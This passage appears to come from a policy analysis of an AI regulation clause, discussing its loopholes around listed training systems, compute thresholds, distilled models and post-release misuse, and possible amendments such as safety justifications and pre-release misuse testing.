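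The clause's main loophole is the list, since a developer could write "the entire internet" and never breach the clause. An inspector would at least see that entry before training began, and the legislature could require a written safety justification for each system on the list. The clause also depends on a compute figure that only the developer knows. OpenAI has not published one for the September model, so the inspector would need access even to companies that say they are below the threshold.

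The distilled model falls outside the rule because of the threshold itself, not because of either weakness. Adding "or any model that the developer trains mainly on such a model's output" would cover it during development. The weapon case would still not be covered, because the customer in that example uses the model after release. To cover that case, a legislature would also need the harm clause or a duty to test models for misuse before releasing them.
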